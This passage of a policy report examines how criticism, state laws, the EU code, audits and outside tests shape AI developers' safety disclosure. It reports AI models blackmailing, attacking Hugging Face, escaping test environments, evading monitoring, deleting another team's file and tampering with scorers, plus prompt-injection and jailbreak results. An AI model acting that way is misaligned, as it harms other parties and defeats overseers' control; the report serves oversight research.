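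Anthropic is a better test, because much of the anger in May 2025 was about behaviour it had disclosed itself. A month later it published an even higher blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4. In 2026 it began issuing Risk Reports, and its system cards still included unflattering results. The company did not stop reporting bad news, though outsiders cannot tell what else it might have published had it faced less criticism.

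Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in the same revision that removed its unconditional commitment to pause. The reaction to revisions made Karnofsky wish the company had started with a less ambitious policy. This is the most direct testimony that criticism can make a developer more cautious, but it concerns what a company is willing to promise rather than what it is willing to report. The distinction is useful to critics because a company can honour a commitment to report bad news by publishing another document, whereas it could lose its place in the market by honouring a commitment to pause.

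Direct requests have also produced some new information. Most of the companies that Wang and colleagues graded had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. A year later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* credited eight of thirteen companies with disclosing such measures, some of which did so for the first time in response to the researchers' questions. The two studies covered different companies, but the second shows that some firms could have disclosed this information earlier.

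The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents from thirteen organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. It rated the progress of the leading organisations and of the rest on four practices.

| Practice | Leaders | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate (the report gives both) |
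| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The leaders made more progress than the rest on reporting incidents, the practice most likely to bring bad press. One would not expect this if criticism were making the most open developers become more like the rest. But these ratings of progress are broad and do not show how much criticism each organisation faced. The Partnership on AI also found that the public still doesn't know how common most kinds of misuse are, and that companies pay more attention to security incidents than to wider harms.

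It also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A developer that dislikes public criticism could tell a regulator more and the public less. A study of published documents would then show a decline in disclosure even if the developer were disclosing more overall.

### Separating criticism from other causes

Too much else changed in these years to infer causes from timing alone. Copyright holders sued AI companies over training data, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. Competition intensified, companies invested heavily in computing power, and California and the European Union introduced new rules. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it is "notoriously difficult" to explain why a company changes what it discloses, because companies rarely give their reasons and usually have several.

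The reasons developers give for withholding information mostly concern competition and legal risk. In 2024 developers told the researchers they worried about trade secrets and legal exposure, and that getting lawyers, engineers and executives to approve a disclosure was slow. In 2025 Google argued that revealing its computing power could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property on 27 of the 100 indicators. These explanations are plausible, but developers may also find them easier to give than admitting they fear bad press.

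Customers can push developers to publish more. The three highest scorers on the Index in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which often need to know what is in a model before they build on it. Some developers said in 2024 that they had taken part in the Index because customers asked about transparency. This fits the economic argument that companies disclose more when their audience notices what they withhold.

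Researchers could start by looking at which information disappears, since different pressures should affect different subjects.

| Pressure | What a developer would probably cut | Where and when the cuts would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of its reports | Alarming test results, candid admissions, exact promises | At the criticised company, soon afterwards |
| Competition | Training data, computing power, model design | Across the industry, as rivals catch up |
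| Legal advice | Data sources, admissions of risk, exact promises | After lawsuits, even at companies that critics ignore |
| New laws | Details and promises beyond what the law requires | At every company the law covers, around the date it takes effect |

By this test, OpenAI seems to have dropped material more because of competition or legal advice than because of criticism. The test can't always be used to distinguish these causes, because a lawyer might delete the same promise that a press officer would delete to avoid criticism.

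Comparing a criticised developer with an uncriticised one could help researchers estimate the effect of criticism. Suppose they list 50 facts about severe risks that a system card could contain. Developer A's cards include an average of 40 before a burst of criticism and 34 afterwards. Developer B, which nobody criticised, goes from 30 to 28 over the same period. If competition and new laws affected both companies equally, they explain two of the six facts that A stopped publishing, and criticism may explain the other four. To trust that estimate, researchers would need several cards from each developer before the criticism, showing that their counts had been changing by similar amounts.

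Bommasani and colleagues modeled a comparison on Raji and Buolamwini's study of facial recognition. Earlier research had found that three companies' systems worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies the earlier research had not covered still had large ones. Public criticism seems to have improved the products. When Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison for transparency in 2024, they found almost no difference. Companies the Index had already graded once scored only about one point higher than the newcomers. The request to file a report probably mattered more than the earlier grade.

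The reaction to Claude Opus 4 would be a natural case to study, with Anthropic as developer A. Choosing developer B is harder because Goldman's prediction was about other companies. If Google and OpenAI both became more cautious after seeing what happened to Anthropic, comparing Anthropic with them would hide the effect. A better comparison might be a company such as IBM, which sells mainly to businesses and has less reason to fear a frightening headline about a chatbot.

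Even a good comparison of published cards would miss results that a company removed before publication and tests that it decided not to run. Evidence of those decisions is in early drafts, reviewers' comments and abandoned test plans. A developer that wanted to show that criticism was making it publish less could let independent researchers read these documents.

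## Laws that make every large developer publish

Governments can require developers to publish safety plans. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. A ban on lying, which Grossman thought would be enough to make sellers reveal the truth, may not be enough for AI because many users never notice which developers keep quiet. A duty to publish can make developers disclose some of what a more suspicious audience would have pushed them to disclose.

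These laws let each developer write its own plan. Once every large developer has published one, the important difference is how specific the plans are, and a developer that makes exact promises can face more legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

### What California requires

California legislators passed SB 53 partly because disclosure was uneven, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

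The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model's contribution counts only if it gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

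The framework has to cover ten topics:

- the national, international and industry standards it draws on
- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, and how the developer tests for them
- the safeguards that follow from those tests
- how the developer reviews tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively itself
- the use of outside assessors
- when and how the developer updates the framework
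- security for the weights of unreleased models
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the developer's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but sets no level of safety it must reach. The developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and then has to comply with what it wrote. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Anthropic proposed a law of this kind in 2025, arguing that it would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. Under SB 53, a large developer can't withdraw its framework, but can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a reason.

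Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A small developer can limit this to basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large one must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

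No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

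Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they have duties under the law but face no fine under it.

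### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote the act to match California's law more closely. Illinois adopted a very similar law in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are in practice a national standard, because leading developers offer their models in all three states.

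The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that put advanced models on the European market. Companies can show they meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a chapter on severe risks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks from January 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
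| Who must have a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Detail required | "Describes" its approach to ten topics | "Describes in detail" how it handles the same topics | As in California | "High-level description" of processes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
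| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Notable addition | – | An office that can write further rules | Annual outside audits | Benefits for companies that sign |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, and can charge those that haven't $1,000 a day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar provision. Anyone looking for developers that don't publish safety plans will be able to start by checking which well-known companies are missing from these lists.

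Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are among the companies that signed *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). xAI signed only the chapter on severe risks. Meta, which had called the code too restrictive, refused to sign. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list of signatories. Companies that didn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

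Mistral could be complying with the code, which it has signed, even though it has published no framework. The code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps people assess or reduce the risks.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. If so, the code rewards companies for making commitments, which could offset some of the criticism those commitments attract.

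### How exact promises create legal risk

Suppose that developers A and B both use software that flags suspicious behaviour by the models they run internally. Their frameworks contain these clauses:

- **Developer A:** "Staff will review every high-priority alert within 24 hours."
- **Developer B:** "Staff will review alerts promptly, taking account of their severity."

In one quarter, each company receives 200 high-priority alerts. Each reviews 190 of them within a day and takes two to three days to review the other ten.

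A has broken its framework, and California's attorney general could prove it from the company's own log. SB 53 does not specify whether ten late reviews are one violation or ten, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $10 million. The actual penalty would probably be much smaller, because it depends on how serious the violation was. B behaved identically, but to penalise B the attorney general would have to persuade a court that three days is not "prompt".

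Suppose both companies announce that they complied with their frameworks. A's statement is wrong because its reviews were late, while B's is hard to fault. The good-faith exception may protect A's statement if its executives reasonably believed it, but the exception does not excuse the late reviews.

A's lawyers might suggest copying B's clause. But A would then have to publish and justify the change, and critics would probably accuse it of weakening its plan. A developer writing its first framework can avoid this by starting with the vague clause. The law is therefore riskiest for companies that wrote detailed plans before it existed.

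A could also move its 24-hour target into a separate voluntary policy and put B's wording in its legal framework. Gallagher accused Anthropic of a similar manoeuvre. If A did this, missing the target would no longer break the law. But SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk wherever they appear, so the attorney general could still sue if A kept telling the public that it met the target when it knew that it didn't.

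These penalties are small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. An official finding that a company broke its safety plan could do more harm, since critics, customers and lawyers in other cases could cite it. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex drew attention to OpenAI's wording even without an official finding.

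Vague frameworks are also risky, especially in New York. A framework that uses only words like "promptly" might not describe "in detail" how a company handles an alert, and the state could then penalise the company for publishing an inadequate document. The risk depends on how strictly officials and judges read "in detail".

### Rules on what a plan must contain

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, says California has to choose early how detailed frameworks should be. Under SB 53, it says, government trusts companies to design their own safety practices but has the means to check their claims. One of its writers now works at the state office that receives developers' incident reports, and another has moved to Anthropic.

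A law could require frameworks to state certain numbers but let each developer choose them. For example, every framework might have to give a deadline for reviewing high-priority alerts. B could no longer write "promptly", but it could promise to review alerts within seven days. With the same ten late reviews, A would still have broken its promise while B kept its own, but readers could at least see that A had set itself a much harder target.

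The law would need a common minimum to treat the two companies equally. If it required every developer to review such alerts within 72 hours, both A and B would comply. A could keep its 24-hour target as a public promise, and face criticism but no fine for missing it. A company that took a week would break the law whatever its framework said.

Anthropic warned in 2025 that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because methods for testing models can become outdated within months. That is a good reason not to name a particular test in a statute, but deadlines and assignments of responsibility should last longer. New York's new office can also revise its rules without waiting for the legislature. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power over frameworks, so the state would need new legislation to set a binding minimum.

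The European code already goes further than California on some points. It expects signatories to develop and release a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks throughout the company. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' frameworks with these requirements, which it could do only because the code gives every company the same list.

Templates could make frameworks easier to compare. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording that anyone may copy, based largely on the code, with blanks for developers to fill in. But a standard format does not guarantee precise promises. A later version by METR (2025) calls for "appropriate safety margins", which is no more exact than B's "promptly". Illinois will require the risk summaries in release reports to be machine-readable, so researchers could search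 many reports for missing results. The requirement does not cover the frameworks themselves.

Developers might accept some common rules more readily than others. OpenAI, for example, has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Such standards would cover the hardest promise for a company to make alone, which is to pause. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause and gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason.

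### Companies and models outside the laws

The state laws treat the computing power used to train a model as a rough sign that it could be dangerous. If a developer found a way to train a powerful model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the laws would not cover it.

Under SB 53, the developer could release a model below that threshold without a release report. If all of a company's models stayed below the threshold, it wouldn't need a framework either, however much money it made.

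California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change these definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have combined computing power with other measures, including a model's performance on tests. A performance threshold would cover a powerful model trained with little computing power.

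The revenue test creates a different gap, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell yet could train a very capable model without having to publish a framework. Anthropic suggested that the requirement might also apply to companies that spend around $1 billion a year on research or equipment, which would include a start-up like this.

SB 53 makes no exception for companies based abroad, and New York's law applies to any covered model developed, deployed or operated in the state. Releasing downloadable weights counts as deployment under both laws, because it makes the model available for others to use and copy. Alibaba's revenue is far above the threshold, so the laws would cover it once it trained a model with enough computing power. But a state could struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer that has no offices or assets in the United States.

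The laws also don't clearly place the duty on an American company that uses the foreign model. They cover a developer if it used the specified amount of computing power itself. A business that downloads a DeepSeek model and adjusts it slightly would probably use far less than that, so it would not have to write a framework for the model, even if DeepSeek never wrote one.

The public learns less about models used only inside a company than about released ones. SB 53 requires frameworks to address risks from internal use, but a developer does not have to publish a report on a model until it releases it. Quarterly summaries of risk assessments go only to the state, and the law does not specify how thorough the assessments must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has a reason to skip an assessment, or do it badly, if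 assessing a risk creates the duty to report it.

### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, examined how the state laws apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Like the California official who spoke at the August hearing, they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

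The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it does not have to cause harm.

Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's models might have met the first condition, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the models might also have been using every available means to complete the task, without trying to hide anything from OpenAI. The second condition was easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not intended to provoke an attack on a real company. The third was the hardest to meet. An autonomous attack shows that models have become more capable, but this one fell far short of the mass casualties or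 huge losses that the laws are meant to prevent.

Under these conditions, the duty to report depends on facts that an investigation would have to establish. A developer may not know whether a model was being deceptive until experts have studied its records, but the state may not learn there is anything to study unless the developer reports it. Even a compulsory report would need little more than the date, the reason the incident qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, which is less than OpenAI gave in its voluntary statement about Hugging Face.

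As long as reporting is mostly voluntary, Arnold and Llerena expect cooperative companies to receive more scrutiny than the rest. The FTC's early interest in Anthropic fits that prediction, although Google's accidents were less serious in some respects. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report surprising behaviour, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even where nobody was harmed. Companies could combine less urgent cases in periodic, anonymous reports, so that developers who looked hard for problems would not suffer for finding them.

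OpenAI has proposed a narrower change, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not a model that fabricated data or hid its mistakes from its own developer.

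If California also made developers report what this monitoring found, Google could not legally have waited until a newspaper called to tell the state about a break-in like this. The public might still not have heard about it, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. The change would therefore do more to equalize how investigators treat companies than how the press covers them.

### Whether the cost favours large companies

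OpenAI used to argue against state rules. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer, and Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following federal or international ones. By July 2026, Lehane (2026) was praising California, New York and Illinois for moving towards a common baseline, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. OpenAI asked California for stricter rules a month after its models attacked Hugging Face.

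The software executive Darren Kimura argued that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews could form a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". It now says its new security measures have caused great cost and delay to its own research.

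A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the states' systems. But developers below the revenue threshold avoid most of the duties, and the largest companies already write much of what SB 53 requires. The objection about cost is stronger against OpenAI's proposal, because continuous monitoring requires engineers and computing power as well as lawyers.

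OpenAI may want to burden its competitors, repair its reputation or prevent another accident, and it could have all three motives at once. It also has an interest in making rivals do what it already does. That is a selfish reason to support the law, but anyone who thinks publishers are at an unfair disadvantage should want much the same thing.

### Federal bills and the threat of override

Federal law places no general duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that publicly traded companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Other laws cover leaks of personal data. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behaviour harms no consumers or investors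 and exposes no protected data.

Congress was considering ways to close this gap when Merken and Scarcella wrote in September 2026. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering legislation to make companies show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. Under one proposal, the commerce secretary could demand evidence of those steps. Such a duty would apply whatever a developer had written in its framework, so vague wording would protect it less.

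In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). The order does not overturn any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Illinois passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

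The states can also defer to federal rules. California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal system instead of the state's. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its law, but only if that standard includes outside audits at least as strict as its own.

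## Testing, audits and protected reporting that do not depend on publication

Anyone can test a released model, even one from a Chinese developer with no American offices, from which California might never collect a fine. Testers don't need a framework or system card, and they can give every developer's model the same tasks. Anthropic did this in its blackmail experiments, although it had an interest in the results. Testers with less at stake have since published comparisons that include developers who say little about safety.

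### How often models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched one of these comparisons, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models through them and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that developers cannot train models on them. One of the 17 tests measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat at ordinary work.

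*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores its work, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

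| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Readers can learn that Grok 4.7 cheated in half its runs even if xAI never mentions it. Downloadable models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. But the model that cheated most came from Google DeepMind, which has a detailed framework and publishes model cards. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between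 8.0% and 19.5%. A buyer who judged Google's models by the company's published documents, or by a single score, could therefore be badly wrong about the one they were using.

Gray Swan's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models in the table is uncertain. The range is not wide enough to close the gap with Grok.

The ranking also changes with the test. Gray Swan measures how well agents resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Over 15 different attacks, the chance that at least one would succeed was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia, which has published a framework.

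Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps control of the results and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Coverage is a more practical problem, because the tracker has reports on 78 models but cheating scores for only 20, and a missing score does not mean that a model passed.

### Government tests of Chinese models

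Governments have also tested models from developers that publish little. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI placed malicious instructions where agents would encounter them while working on other tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than leading American models. In the simulation, agents that followed them sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

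In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release, before the company was due to make the weights available. Moonshot was not among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR had counted the previous December. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

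The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a route to the target, so a real company should be harder to attack. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The results show that Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than those models and that its safeguards did not stop it from attacking, but not how its safeguards compare with any other model's.

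Moonshot's Kimi K3 may also have escaped from a test, as OpenAI's models did. In August the American security firm Frontier Security reported that the model had broken out of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). OpenAI could decide when to admit that the escaped models were its own because it was running the test, but Moonshot had no such choice because someone else was testing its model.

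Government scrutiny can also be uneven. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, but that instruction does not cover Mistral or xAI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI ran American models through the same tests, so neither the instruction nor his remark makes the measurements wrong.

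Several of these evaluations also measure ability more than safety. CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI's main finding about DeepSeek V4 was that it trailed the best American models by about eight months. Officials need this information because more capable models need stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show how carefully DeepSeek works.

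### What outside tests miss

Testers may overlook misconduct even in a model they can use freely. UK AISI has another AI model read all of a tested model's reasoning and actions and label any cheating. The institute checked this monitor against examples people had found by hand, and treats the amount of cheating it finds as a minimum because it can miss cases.

A more serious gap is that outsiders cannot test an internal model, such as the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack, unless its developer shares it. The failures that come to light are then those of the developers that share. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests of models that developers had shared with it. A developer that shares nothing with METR cannot appear in that part of the list, however badly its internal models behave.

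Nobody can tell from a model's answers whether staff were watching the tests or whether managers listened to their warnings. The New York Times obtained emails about OpenAI's conduct in the months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, staff had raised security concerns that the company ignored, while executives pressed for faster testing. An auditor with access to the company's records could have found this without a leak.

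### Audits under the White House commitments

At the White House in late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to such audits. They promised internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended, with staff who have enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They also promised independent assessments of those controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

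Reuters later reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company may choose its auditor a month before the standards for the audit are settled. It could use that month to influence the standards, or it could pick a firm that it expects to interpret them leniently.

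Duball describes an independent committee of each company's board that will review progress reports on the controls, but mentions no duty to publish the reports. The board is the right audience if the aim is to get problems fixed, because its members can overrule an executive who wants to skip a test. But customers and reporters who cannot see the findings will keep comparing the companies by what each chooses to publish.

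The audits will cover xAI, which publishes little, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot or Mistral, which are outside the agreement. The companies that publish most will therefore face another examination that most developers that publish little will avoid, and a leaked audit could give their critics still more material. Illinois's annual audits will not require a company's consent, but they cover only developers that meet the state's thresholds.

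### The federal review framework

The US government also finished a voluntary framework on 1 August 2026 for reviewing certain powerful models before their release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House had announced the framework but would not release it. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, officials previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while the others don't know what the framework contains.

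If xAI and Anthropic both submitted models for this review, officials could compare them on the same tests, even if xAI published nothing. Those officials might then stop relying on system cards to decide which company to worry about. The public could not make the same comparison, so a reporter writing about Anthropic's latest card would not know whether xAI's model had done worse on the government's tests.

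Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed test of whether a model can build a weapon might help someone build one. Developers could also train their models to pass any test they had seen, which is why Gray Swan hides its questions. But the government could keep its questions secret and still publish the kinds of danger it tests for and name the models it has reviewed and the companies that declined.

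### Cotra's argument for open evidence

Even if auditors published their verdicts, readers might not know how to interpret them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the current enthusiasm for auditing safety claims is premature, because an auditor can verify a claim only if it is clear and there is an accepted way to measure it. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise", and that nobody has a settled method for telling whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that the model learned to do well on that kind of test.

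She therefore wants outside investigators to act more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about what might go wrong, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can.

If an auditor reports only that a developer's monitoring is "adequate", readers can only decide whether to trust the auditor. If the auditor reports that it planted 20 cases of misconduct and the monitoring caught 17, readers can judge whether 85% is good enough and ask what the three missed cases had in common. A rival developer can also run the same test on its own monitoring.

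Cotra notes that researchers at AI companies read one another's system cards and risk reports to learn how to handle practical problems, but that these documents rarely contain enough detail. Publishing the evidence would also allow scrutiny by scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from moving fast. It would expose weak auditors too, because when an auditor publishes only a conclusion, nobody can tell whether the company hired a friendly one.

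METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack came close to this standard. METR publicly described its methods but withheld its prompts and code, and Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some commercial secrets. Outsiders also still have to trust that the investigators are not lying.

Her argument is a strong objection to the White House plan, in which auditors will report on new and disputed methods to a handful of directors. But it is less helpful for equalising scrutiny, because investigators need a developer's permission to examine its systems. If OpenAI lets METR in and DeepSeek does not, open evidence will make only OpenAI's faults more visible. Companies may also be reluctant to admit investigators, or to report their own accidents, if every detail will be published.

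### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

Aviation has dealt with a similar fear for fifty years. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA jet made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

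The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA. NASA staff remove identifying details and add the report to a public database.

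The FAA cannot use a safety report sent to NASA as evidence to punish the person who wrote it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or mistakes that show a pilot is not competent to fly. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years cannot use it to escape a penalty. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. A pilot who strays off course but lands safely can report the mistake with few consequences, but reporting a crash does not prevent an investigation.

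### A safe harbour for AI incidents

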